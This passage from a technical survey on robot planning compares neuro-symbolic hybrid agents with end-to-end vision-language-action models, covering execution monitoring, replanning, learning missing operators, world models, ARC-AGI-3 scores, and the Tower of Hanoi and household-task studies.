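Execution monitoring compares what the robot observes with what the plan expects. *Symskill* describes a system that checks the maintenance conditions while a skill runs and the expected effects when it ends. If a check fails, the best response depends on the cause. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes mistakes about meaning, errors in the estimated state, infeasible plans, failed skills and changes from outside. A wrong state estimate may need only another observation, a failed skill may need a different grasp, and an infeasible plan has to be replaced.

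The monitor can be wrong, so some systems avoid relying on one estimate of the state. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a system that keeps 16 simulated versions of the current situation, which differ in the quantities the robot is unsure of. It treats an expected fact as false if it holds in fewer than half of these versions. By default, the system then stops the plan and lets the agent revise it.

A surprise does not always call for a new plan. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) uses a method that works backwards from the goal to find which facts the rest of the plan needs at each point:

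needed before an action = (needed after it − facts it adds) ∪ its preconditions

Take the plan to pick the eraser out of the bin, wipe the table and put the eraser back, and assume that putting it back requires an open bin. The robot can resume the plan at any of these points:

| Next action | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| Pick | In(eraser, bin), Open(bin), HandEmpty |
| Wipe | Holding(eraser), Open(bin) |
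| PutIn | Holding(eraser), Open(bin), Clean(table) |

If the owner wipes the table while the robot is holding the eraser, the facts match the last row and the robot can skip to putting the eraser back. If the eraser falls into the bin, the facts match the first row and the robot can start again with Pick. If it rolls under the sofa, no row matches and the robot needs a new plan. The 2026 paper extends this method to facts that follow from other facts by a rule, such as "no toy is on the table".

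### When replanning goes round in circles

Retrying a failed skill works well when failures are random. A grasp that succeeds 80% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts. But many failures have a cause that persists between attempts, and *Symskill* notes that repeating a failed skill without replanning typically leads to another failure. Its system therefore shifts the learned movement before trying again, much as a bilevel planner draws a new sample.

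Replanning can also repeat a mistake. A planner that receives the same facts will usually return the same plan, so either the facts or the available choices have to change. In an example from Azran and colleagues, a robot has to take a bowl from a closed cabinet to the sink. The VLM's output doesn't indicate that the bowl is in the cabinet, so the planner keeps sending the robot to a bowl it cannot see. RoVLaP allows for the possibility that the bowl is in the cabinet, so it has the robot open the cabinet first.

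The opposite problem arises when the facts change too easily. A VLM's answers can vary a great deal from one image to the next, so a robot that replans after every mismatch may replan constantly. RoVLaP replans only when the states its plan was designed for have become too improbable, the next action looks unsafe, or the plan has ended without reaching the goal. One odd answer is often not enough to make those states too improbable, but several confident answers in a row can be.

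On ViPlan's home tasks, RoVLaP called its planner 2.3 times per simple task, 1.5 times per medium task and 1.9 times per hard task. A system that treated every VLM answer as certain called its planner 4.4, 6.4 and 10.3 times. Some of that difference comes from RoVLaP's higher success rate, since a robot stops replanning once it finishes its task.

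## Trial and error when the agent's knowledge is incomplete

Replanning can only recombine the operators a robot already has. If none of them covers the kind of handle on a cabinet, the robot has to experiment, which is slow when the only feedback is whether the whole task succeeded.

### Why a reward at the end is not enough

Suppose a task takes seven steps, the robot has ten choices at each step, and only one sequence works. A random attempt succeeds with probability

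(1/10)⁷ = 1 in 10,000,000

At one attempt a minute, ten million attempts would take 19 years. Every attempt before the first success receives a reward of 0, so reinforcement learning treats an attempt with six correct steps the same as one with none.

Symbolic subgoals break up the search. If each correct step makes a fact true, such as Open(bin), and the robot can detect that fact, it can search for one step at a time. This takes ten tries per step on average, or 70 in all. Even a single subgoal after the fourth step cuts the average to 10⁴ + 10³ = 11,000 tries. Both figures assume that the robot can reliably return to the last subgoal it reached, and that the subgoal is on the way to the goal.

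Demonstrations make each step more likely to be right from the start. A policy that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a seven-step task in 21% of attempts, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to learn from. At 50% per step, it completes the task in fewer than 1% of attempts.

### NS-VLA: following a plan while practising

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NS-VLA*, combine demonstrations, a symbolic plan and practice. Their system splits the policy into two factors:

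π(u, A | history) = π_high(u | history) · π_low(A | u, history)

Here u is the current step of the plan and A is a chunk of movement. A fixed grammar with seven verbs turns the instruction into the plan. For example, "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes three steps: pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer, and close the drawer. The movement network is VLA-Adapter, an existing small VLA, which receives the original instruction and the current step.

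A pointer tracks the current step. It advances when a small classifier classifies the step as finished and, for steps that involve grasping, the gripper also passes a rule-based check. A pick, for example, passes only if the gripper has a command to close and something is holding its fingers apart. The pointer never moves back, so if the bowl falls out on the way to the drawer, the plan cannot return to picking it up.

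Zhu and colleagues gave the system five demonstrations of each task and cut them into steps wherever the gripper opened or closed. Two of the tasks involve picking up the alphabet soup, for instance, so recordings of both train the same step. The robot then practised ten long tasks in simulation, with eight rounds of eight attempts per task, or 640 attempts in all. After each round, the system trained the policy to imitate the demonstrations and its own successful attempts. It gave no reward for completing part of a task, so the plan helped by making complete successes common enough to learn from.

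NS-VLA succeeded in 195 of the 640 practice attempts. VLA-Adapter, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and without a plan, succeeded in none, so it had no successes to learn from. On 500 test runs of the long tasks, practice raised NS-VLA's success rate from 28.2% to 40.6%.

The zero probably exaggerates the difference. VLA-Adapter's results depended heavily on the random seed used in training. Over three seeds it averaged 29.5% on the long tasks, with a standard deviation of 25.6 points, which is almost exactly what runs of 0%, 44% and 44% would give. In the component tests, the version without step instructions scored 0.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore seems to have started from a failed training run, and might have done much better from one of the others. NS-VLA averaged 45.3% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so the clearest benefit of the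 plan is that training fails less often.

These are the main results, in per cent. All the systems learned from the same five demonstrations per task. LIBERO-Plus contains versions of the LIBERO tasks with changes such as new lighting, camera positions or wording.

| Tasks | NS-VLA | VLA-Adapter | Best of ten other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 96.0 | 90.0 | 79.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | 87.0 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
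| LIBERO-Goal | 81.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| LIBERO-Long | 42.0 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| LIBERO average | 76.5 | 71.2 | 60.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 51.8 | 45.4 | 28.9 |

Only the Long tasks have plans with more than one step. On the others, the plan is just the instruction, and Zhu and colleagues prove that NS-VLA then works in the same way as VLA-Adapter. The six-point lead on Spatial must therefore come from something other than planning, most likely the extra practice. Planning also doesn't clearly explain the results on a real robot arm, where NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 runs and VLA-Adapter in 40. The lead was 20 points both for simple picking and for tasks that chain picking and placing.

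The baselines all have at most 2 billion parameters, which excludes π0.5, and the Long tests use tasks the robot trained on. The results therefore concern learning from few demonstrations and provide little evidence about new combinations. The fixed grammar also cannot add a step the instruction leaves out, such as opening a closed drawer.

### When an operator is missing

A symbolic agent has the opposite problem. It can find a seven-step plan in a fraction of a second, but only if it has an operator describing every step. Two systems from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University use trial and error to fill such gaps.

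In Thierauf and Scheutz's *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations*, a robot arm has to move food from a cabinet in a toy kitchen to a pot. The researchers deliberately left out the operator for opening the cabinet, so the planner finds no plan. The robot then builds its own simulations of the kitchen:

1. A VLM picks the objects it can see from a list for which the robot has 3D models, and describes where they are relative to each other.
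2. Where the image leaves something open, the system makes one simulation for each possibility. In one the cabinet handle has to turn, and in another it only needs a pull.
3. The system picks a simulation and uses reinforcement learning to find a change that reaches the goal. The learner moves the objects directly, with no simulated arm, so it learns that the door has to open but not how the arm should move. Conventional motion software works that out afterwards.
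4. The robot tries the result in the real kitchen. If the outcome differs from a simulation's prediction, the system discards that simulation and picks another.

The robot first tried to turn the handle. The force at its wrist showed that this had failed, so the system discarded the simulations in which the handle turned. The robot then pulled, the door opened, and the ordinary planner took over and finished the task.

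Discarding whole simulations is efficient because one failure can rule out many at once. If the handle could turn or pull and the door could open in three directions, there would be six simulations, and one failed turn would eliminate three. The method works only if the correct simulation is in the set, so a system that modelled only hinged doors would fail on a sliding one.

The evidence is a single staged demonstration, in which Thierauf and Scheutz forced the wrong first choice to show the recovery and told the robot where the food was. They argue that repeated trials would be uninformative because the system is deterministic. But a VLM's answers and a gripper's hold on a handle vary, so one success doesn't show how often the method works.

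*Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) starts from an operator that stops working. In its example, a robot cannot reach a table because someone has closed the door. The robot does not yet know the cause, so it excludes the table from its rule for reaching places but keeps using the rule for the chair and the kitchen. It then explores with two sources of reward.

The curiosity reward is the error of a neural network that predicts what the robot's actions will do:

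R_curiosity = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖²

The reward is large if the network predicts that the door will stay shut but it opens. The reward shrinks as the network learns what pushing the door does, and the robot moves on to something less familiar. Whenever the facts change in a new way, the system records the change as a possible operator with variables, so after picking up an apple, it can plan to pick up an orange, although it has never done so.

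The other reward comes from plans built with these unproven operators. If the plan is "open the door, then reach the table", the robot earns a reward for completing each step in that order, so the plan supplies the subgoals that the original task lacked. A plan may be wrong, because an operator learned from an apple might not apply to a melon, so the system adjusts the costs of the operators in the plan. It divides them by a constant θ if the robot's average reward improves and multiplies them by θ if it doesn't. With θ = 2, an operator that cost 20 would cost 40 after a round without progress, and the planner would tend to choose another route. Once a learned policy succeeds often enough, the system adds it to the symbolic model as a new or revised operator.

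Lorang and colleagues report that hybrid systems often need millions of interactions to adapt to even minor changes. In simulated manipulation tasks with a series of unexpected changes, their system learned faster than earlier hybrid methods. It still depends on the predicates it started with. If the door has a lock and no predicate describes locks, the same push will only sometimes work, and the robot cannot represent the difference. It would first have to invent a predicate. Systems that learn predicates from demonstrations do this before the robot starts work.

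### Planning inside a learned simulator

A robot can also predict the results of its actions without any symbols. A neural world model takes a compressed version of the current camera image, z, and a proposed action, a, and predicts the next compressed image:

ẑ_next = f(z, a)

Given a picture of the goal, the robot can choose its movements in a loop:

1. Compress the current image and the goal image.
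2. Draw a few hundred random sequences of actions.
3. Use f to predict where each sequence leads, feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point.
4. Keep the sequences whose final prediction is closest to the goal, draw new ones similar to them, and repeat a few times.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, take a new image and start again.

The model works with the whole image, so nobody has to decide in advance whether "open" means 50 degrees or 60. It can also learn from video without rewards or labels.

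V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, plans in this way. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, and picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. It took about 16 seconds to choose each action. For these tasks, people also gave it pictures of intermediate stages, such as the object in the gripper, so V-JEPA 2 relied on subgoals too.

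The Dreamer systems of Danijar Hafner and colleagues train a policy on predicted sequences, so the finished agent can act without first comparing candidate actions. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, was the first system to mine diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. Mining a diamond requires a long chain of tools and materials, and the agent received a reward for each of 12 milestones along the way. Dreamer 4, from the same year, learned entirely from recordings of people playing and found diamonds in a small share of its attempts.

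V-JEPA 2's results and GR00T 2's 40% success rate on tasks new to the robot come from individual tasks, so they don't show how well either model could plan a long sequence of tasks.

Long chains are difficult because each prediction starts from the last one, errors included. Suppose every prediction adds an error of 1 mm, and the physical situation multiplies any existing error by L. After H steps the total is

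1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1) mm

| Steps predicted | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 mm | 5 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 10 | 4.5 mm | 10 mm | 26 mm |
| 20 | 4.9 mm | 20 mm | 187 mm |

Pushing a block into a corner is like the first column because the walls correct small errors, while a ball rolling along a narrow ledge is like the last column. Taking a new image after every action removes the accumulated error, but it doesn't help with a choice that depends on the distant future, such as how to grip a hook that the robot will need much later. DreamerV3 limits the problem by predicting only about 15 steps ahead and using a learned estimate of the reward beyond that.

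In a symbolic state, a fact such as Holding(eraser) stays true until an action changes it, so a planner can predict 200 steps ahead without small errors building up. But if the fact was wrong at the start, or the eraser slips, the rest of the plan is based on a mistake.

### Games that come without rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of video games that tests whether an agent can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, stresses that the agent never receives instructions or an objective. It has to act to find out which shapes are objects, what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways.

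Solving a game by brute force earns little credit. *Schema* (2026) gives the scoring formula. If an agent completes the first k of a game's L levels, using a_l actions on level l where people needed h_l, its score is

Σ l · min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

where the sum runs over the completed levels. The score also cannot exceed the share of points available for those levels. Suppose a game has three levels. An agent matches the human count on level 1, takes twice as many actions as people on level 2, and never finishes level 3. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6 = 25%.

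When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.78%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%, according to The Decoder. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

The table combines standard scores from ARC Prize and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with the highest scores on ARC Prize's results page and in its September report.

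| Model | Standard software (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

For the OpenAI models, the main difference between the two columns is memory. The standard software lets a model keep notes between moves. The adapted version also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed all six levels of a game where no frontier model had got past the first. An agent that forgets which experiments it has done has to repeat them, and the scoring formula penalises every repetition.

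ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra, as it plays, writes the game's mechanics as logical rules and develops a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. A general-purpose network has thus developed something like operators without being given a format for them. Under the strict definition of neuro-symbolic systems, these notes would count only if a program executed or checked them.

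*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the 25 public games by itself and 95.35% with this system. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because the agent replayed any game in which it scored below 80, with the model reasoning for longer, and kept the better score. Better memory could also explain part of the gain. Even so, an improvement of 82 points with no change to the model's weights is strong evidence that an explicit, testable model of the rules helps.

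The approach also works with far less computing power. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open model that controls MotorMind's robot arm. Running offline on a single graphics card, the agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. They scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. But many smaller models still score close to zero without such a system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3 but 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, where the model infers a rule from the worked examples it is given, which is evidently easier than finding out which examples to collect.

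Part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 games is seeing what is in the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of these games, which use short strings instead of pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five when scores on the original games were still low. The text versions could not reproduce all the spatial logic, so they may have been easier in other ways too.

A robot has a harder version of both problems. In the game, the agent sees the grid exactly, nothing changes until it moves, and a bad experiment wastes only one action. In a kitchen, the robot's images are noisy, a door may stick on one attempt in five, and glasses break. GPT-6 Astra's best run also cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. That is a lot to spend on learning how one cabinet opens, unless the robot can remember the rule and reuse it.

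## Direct comparisons of hybrid and end-to-end agents

Writing down rules helped language models in ARC-AGI-3, but those games involve no camera or gripper. Two 2026 studies compared hybrid and end-to-end agents on embodied tasks, one with a block puzzle for a robot arm and the other with household chores. The hybrids did much better in both, but the planner was only one of several differences between the agents being compared.

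### The Tower of Hanoi study

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated version of the Tower of Hanoi. A tower of blocks starts in the leftmost of three areas, with the largest block at the bottom. The robot has to rebuild it in the rightmost area, moving one block at a time and never putting a larger block on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n blocks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three blocks and 15 for four.

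The end-to-end agent was π0, fine-tuned on 300 recordings. Half of the recordings were complete solutions with three blocks, and the other half started from random legal positions. The instruction was always "Play Towers of Hanoi".

Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, had introduced the hybrid about six months earlier. In the newer study it has four parts:

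- **Detector:** a trained network finds the blocks in two camera images, and a small regression model estimates their positions in three dimensions.
- **Rule learner:** a logic solver works out predicates and operators from demonstrations and writes them in PDDL.
- **Planner:** Metric-FF, a classical planner, finds the sequence of moves.
- **Controllers:** small networks carry out each move in stages, such as reaching for the block, grasping it, reaching the destination and letting go.

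Each controller receives only the positions of the objects in its operator, measured from the gripper. When the robot moves block 1 to the right-hand area, the controller's output does not depend on where the other blocks are.

The rule learner starts from a graph whose nodes are arrangements of blocks. Each demonstration links the arrangement before a move to the arrangement after it. A person labels the link with the name of the skill and compares photographs to match nodes that show the same arrangement. The solver then searches for the simplest predicates and operators that would produce exactly this graph. Nobody has to name a predicate, and the operators also apply when there is an extra block because they have variables.

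The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of moving single blocks and never saw a solved puzzle. However, its data also specified which arrangements were linked by a feasible move. Lorang and colleagues assume that the resulting graph includes every legal move, so a missing link means the move is illegal. For three blocks, the full graph has 27 arrangements and 39 links. π0's recordings also contained only legal moves, but nothing in them marked the absent moves as forbidden.

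Duggan and colleagues also tested a second version of π0. They fine-tuned it on short commands such as "Pick the red block" and gave it a correct plan, one step at a time.

| | Hybrid | π0 | π0 with correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move, success (%) | 99.0 | 87.0 | 59.6 |
| Three blocks, success (%) | 95 | 34 | 0 |
| Four blocks, success (%) | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Training time (hours) | 0.6 | 40.4 | 39.7 |
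| Training energy (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

Training π0 took 68.5 megajoules, about 80 times as much energy as training the hybrid. This is only 19 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car uses in 100 km, but the difference in energy use during operation would add up over a robot's lifetime. Dividing the energy per attempt by the success rate gives about 23 kilojoules for each three-block puzzle that π0 solved and 0.9 kilojoules for each one the hybrid solved. These figures leave out the pretraining of π0, which took far more data but also serves many other tasks.

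### Small differences in reliability add up

A three-block solution needs seven moves in a row to succeed. If every move succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of solving the puzzle is p⁷:

| | Success on one move | Predicted for seven moves (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.99 | 93 | 95 |
| π0 | 0.87 | 38 | 34 |
| π0 with correct plans | 0.596 | 3 | 0 |

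This calculation does not come from the study, and it makes the strong assumption that moves are independent. Still, it predicts nearly the whole gap on three blocks without any difference in planning ability. It also agrees with the observations of Duggan and colleagues, who attribute most of π0's failures to execution because the robot often retried a missed grasp and then missed the target again.

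A constant 13% risk of failure per move fits π0's totals better than it fits when the failures happened. Many attempts ended within the first two moves, and most of those that got further finished. If the risk were constant, about half of the attempts that got past the second move would have failed later.

Unreliable movement explains much less of the failure on four blocks. If each of the fifteen moves had an 87% chance of succeeding, π0 would complete the task 12% of the time, but it never did, and on average it completed only 2.5% of the task. Both versions of π0 seemed to be replaying the three-block solution, which starts by moving the smallest block to the right-hand area, whereas with four blocks it has to go to the middle first.

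The version that received plans had the correct instruction for this step but still carried the block to the right. It completed the step only when it happened to drop the block over the middle area on the way. This looks like the vision shortcut, in which a familiar scene outweighs the instruction.

The 0% result with correct plans is therefore weak evidence about the value of planning, because that version of π0 failed two steps out of five and a plan couldn't help it much. It was worse at single moves than the other version, possibly because its commands covered so many combinations of blocks and places.

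The study also gives some evidence that a language model could have done the planning. GPT-5 received the rules and pictures of the start and goal, and 84% of its 50 plans were optimal, while the rest were invalid. Two small open models produced no valid plans. GPT-5's rate is far above π0's success rate, though Duggan and colleagues conclude that VLMs are not reliable planners. If GPT-5 planned three-block puzzles at that rate and the hybrid's controllers carried out its plans, the combination would solve roughly 0.84 × 0.95 ≈ 80% of them, but nobody has tested this.

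Azirar and colleagues also compared planning methods on Hanoi and block-stacking tasks, and symbolic search beat direct planning by a wide margin. Their VLM had to write the whole plan in one pass, with no chance to correct it.

### What else differed in the Hanoi study

The hybrid had several advantages unrelated to its planner. People labelled its transitions and matched its arrangements. It also had a detector trained to locate the blocks, while π0 had to learn to locate them from images as part of learning to move. Training such a detector requires images with known object positions, which are easy to get from a simulator but much harder to get in a kitchen.

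π0 may also have had a handicap. The standard fine-tuning script included a conversion meant for recordings of absolute positions, and the researchers left it on although their recordings already contained relative movements. They report that turning it off did not change the overall trends.

The study also covers only one VLA, from 2024, and one puzzle, which is close to ideal for a symbolic planner because a few predicates describe everything relevant to solving it. In the earlier work, Lorang and colleagues also tested their method on stacking, assembly, kitchen and forklift tasks, but they compared it with imitation-learning networks trained from scratch and gave their system object positions directly. On the Hanoi task, those networks failed even with 500 full demonstrations.

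### A newer VLA and a planner without predicates

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Quantized World Model*, tested π0.5, the successor to π0, on a four-disk Tower of Hanoi with a real robot arm. Their own system, VQ-WM, searches for a plan but has no predicates or operators. It works in four steps:

1. It trains a controller to move the robot from the current camera image towards a nearby target image.
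2. It selects a set of recorded situations such that the controller can reach at least one of them from any situation in the data within a fixed number of steps.
3. It trains a network to predict which of the selected situations can follow which.
4. It runs breadth-first search over them to find the shortest path to the goal, then has the controller visit each one in turn.

The second step fits the plan to the robot's abilities. In a simulated version of the puzzle, success peaked at about 90% with this method, compared with about 40% when the system grouped situations by the similarity of their internal vectors. Two images can look alike even when the controller cannot get from one to the other.

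The researchers also tested Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts images and actions together, as GR00T 2 does. They ran six versions of the puzzle three times each and measured the average share of the task completed:

| Task and training data | π0.5 (%) | Cosmos Policy (%) | VQ-WM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move, full demonstrations | 100 | 100 | – |
| 15 moves, full demonstrations | 23 | 76 | 99.6 |
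| 15 moves, only short stretches of play | 3 | 5 | 100 |

The last row shows the recombination test. The training data for π0.5 and Cosmos Policy contained sequences of up to five moves, but neither model could combine them into a full solution, so using a newer VLA did not close the gap.

In the second row, π0.5 was trained on complete solutions to the same six puzzles. If compounding errors alone explained its 23% average success rate, it would have to fail about 22% of its moves, which is hard to reconcile with its 100% success on single moves. Moves in a long task are probably harder, for instance because each one can leave a disk slightly out of place for the next.

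VQ-WM also benefited from information about the rules. A symbolic planner generated the legal moves in its data, and its search excludes transitions absent from that data, so its plans cannot contain illegal moves. However, VQ-WM has no variables. Each of its situations is a whole scene, so adding a fifth disk would require new recordings, whereas the Tufts hybrid could apply its three-block rules to four blocks.

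### The household study

Both Hanoi studies do not separate differences in planning from differences in movement. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using two simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld, in which the agent chooses whole steps such as "grab wineglass" and the simulator carries out the movement.

Their hybrid first explores. A VLM receives camera images and the names of the relevant objects, and chooses where to go, what to open and when to look around. A control program tracks what the agent has inspected. It accepts a fact such as Inside(apple, fridge) only when several views support it or an interaction confirms it, such as picking the object up and putting it back. Exploration ends when the agent has the facts the goal requires, the VLM decides to stop, or the agent runs out of steps.

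The hybrid then plans without any further images. A language model writes the plan one token at a time, and a method called constrained decoding blocks every token that cannot lead to a possible action. If s is the symbolic state, u is the part of the action written so far and v is a candidate for the next token, the new probability is

p′(v | s, u) ∝ p(v | u) if u followed by v begins an action whose preconditions hold in s, and 0 otherwise

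Suppose the agent is holding a wineglass next to a closed dishwasher. The model gives "putin" a probability of 0.7, "open" 0.2 and "walk" 0.1. Since putting the glass in requires an open door, the system sets "putin" to 0 and rescales the other two to 0.67 and 0.33. After each complete action, it updates the state and recalculates which actions are possible.

Every plan produced this way is executable, provided that the rules and the starting facts are correct. It may still be useless, because an agent can walk back and forth between two rooms for ever without breaking a rule. The hybrid therefore adds Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial plans and tries the most promising branches more often. At each point it picks the token with the highest

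Q + c · p′ · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the estimated value of continuing with this token, N is the number of times the search has visited this point, n is the number of times it has tried this token, and c is a constant. The second term favours tokens that are likely under the language model and that the search has rarely tried. Plans that reach the goal receive a fixed reward. Others lose points for their length and for their distance from the goal, as estimated by standard planning heuristics.

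The researchers ran 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld. For comparison, the same Qwen3.5 models acted directly, choosing one action after each new image. So did Google's Gemini 3 Flash and RoboBrain 2.0, an open model trained for robots. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model (billions of parameters) | VirtualHome, hybrid | VirtualHome, direct | ALFWorld, hybrid | ALFWorld, direct |
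|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (4) | 94.5 | 5.5 | 90.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 99.5 | 10.0 | 97.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (27) | 99.0 | 62.5 | 95.5 | 26.9 |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (32) | – | 27.0 | – | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 91.0 | – | 50.8 |

The size of the gap depends on the model and the task. In VirtualHome, Gemini came close to the smallest hybrid. Three further runs with more reasoning averaged 87.2%, which was not significantly different statistically from the hybrid's 94.5%. In ALFWorld, those runs averaged 55.0%, far below every hybrid.

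### Rules and search together

The most informative test gave five planning methods the same starting facts from the exploration phase, so differences in vision could not affect the comparison. All five used the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Planning method | VirtualHome (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan directly | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| Reason at length, then write it | 59.0 | 16.9 |
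| Constrained decoding only | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| Tree search only | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| Both | 99.0 | 95.5 |

In VirtualHome, where successful plans averaged 6.4 actions and never exceeded eight, either addition alone was enough. ALFWorld plans could run to 30 actions and involved more objects of the same kind, and neither addition alone completed more than a third of the tasks. Constrained decoding can commit to an action that is possible but doesn't advance the task. Search can recover from such a choice, but without constraints it spends much of its limited time on impossible actions. Combining the two limits the search to plans that could work.

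The hybrid's remaining failures came mostly from exploration. Averaged over the three model sizes, it failed to get the right facts in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. A typical cause was a small object that blended into its background, such as a fork on a table. It had usable facts and still missed the goal in only 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks.

When acting directly, the Qwen models failed in other ways. In 64.2% of VirtualHome attempts, they chose actions that were possible but never completed the task. In ALFWorld, 39.8% of attempts ended because the chosen actions could not be carried out, and another 48.8% ended without reaching the goal. Even the largest Qwen model got stuck in a loop in 42.5% of ALFWorld tasks, although it received its previous actions and their outcomes as text.

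However, the hybrid had information that the direct agents had to infer. People had written the preconditions and effects of every action in PDDL, and a program converted the benchmark's goal annotations into logical form. The direct agents received the goal in words and a list of action names. The Qwen models also had to answer without reasoning first. The comparison therefore measures the value of a correct description of the world as much as that of the hybrid design.

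The ablation also leaves out an ordinary classical planner, which could do the planning by itself because the facts, the rules and the goal are all in PDDL. Albinhassan and colleagues do not report a test of one, so their results don't show that the planning phase needed a language model, though they are good evidence for explicit rules and search.

### Marcus, Sutton and the argument about scale

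The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, sees the Tufts results as support for a long-held view that neural networks should recognise patterns and leave planning to classical methods. He compares these results with those of a 2025 Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which language models solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but failed on larger ones. On this reading, VLAs have the same weakness.

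The four-block result fits that reading, since π0 repeated a memorised solution that no longer applied, but the three-block result does not. π0 solved only 34% of the three-block puzzles, even though its training data included the same set-up, and most of its failures were inaccurate movements. GPT-5 planned well in the same study, and frontier language models have since matched classical planners on much larger problems given as text. Marcus also cautions that the Tufts hybrid is purpose-built, and that a general system would have to work out what it needs for each new occasion.

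The hybrid's short training time more likely reflects its small networks and simplified inputs than reduced trial and error, because both agents in this study learned by imitating recordings. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* quotes Matthias Scheutz, who leads the laboratory, as saying that rules limit trial and error during learning. That may be true of other systems from the laboratory.

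The best-known case against building in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The essay reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first made progress by building in human knowledge, but general methods that used more computation later did better. Sutton specifically warned against building in simple ideas about space and objects, and a predicate such as On(x, y) encodes one of these ideas.

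Marcus, in *Game over for pure LLMs*, calls the thesis of Sutton's essay overstated. But Sutton is less opposed to hybrids than the dispute suggests, because he names both learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. His objection applies to hand-written predicates and operators, not to the planner's search. By this standard, VQ-WM, which learns its own states and then searches over them, is closer to Sutton's advice than π0, which doesn't search.

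The household results partly follow the pattern that Sutton described. Increasing the model's size from 4 to 27 billion parameters cut the hybrid's lead from 89 points to 37 in VirtualHome and from 89 to 69 in ALFWorld. The hybrid was already near 100%, so larger models could only narrow the gap. Three sizes of one model are not enough to predict when the lead would disappear, and Gemini 3 Flash is well behind today's best models. The hybrid also needed fewer images per task, about four or five with the largest Qwen model, while Gemini needed 11 in VirtualHome and 23 in ALFWorld.

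MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a debate at the 2025 ICRA conference on whether data will solve robotics. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued that data will be critical. Tedrake gave the example of a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As its training data grew, it began to recover from mistakes without anyone programming it to. Leslie Kaelbling, a co-author of *From Skills to Symbols*, answered that without models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard added that real-world robot data is scarce and that tasks vary endlessly.

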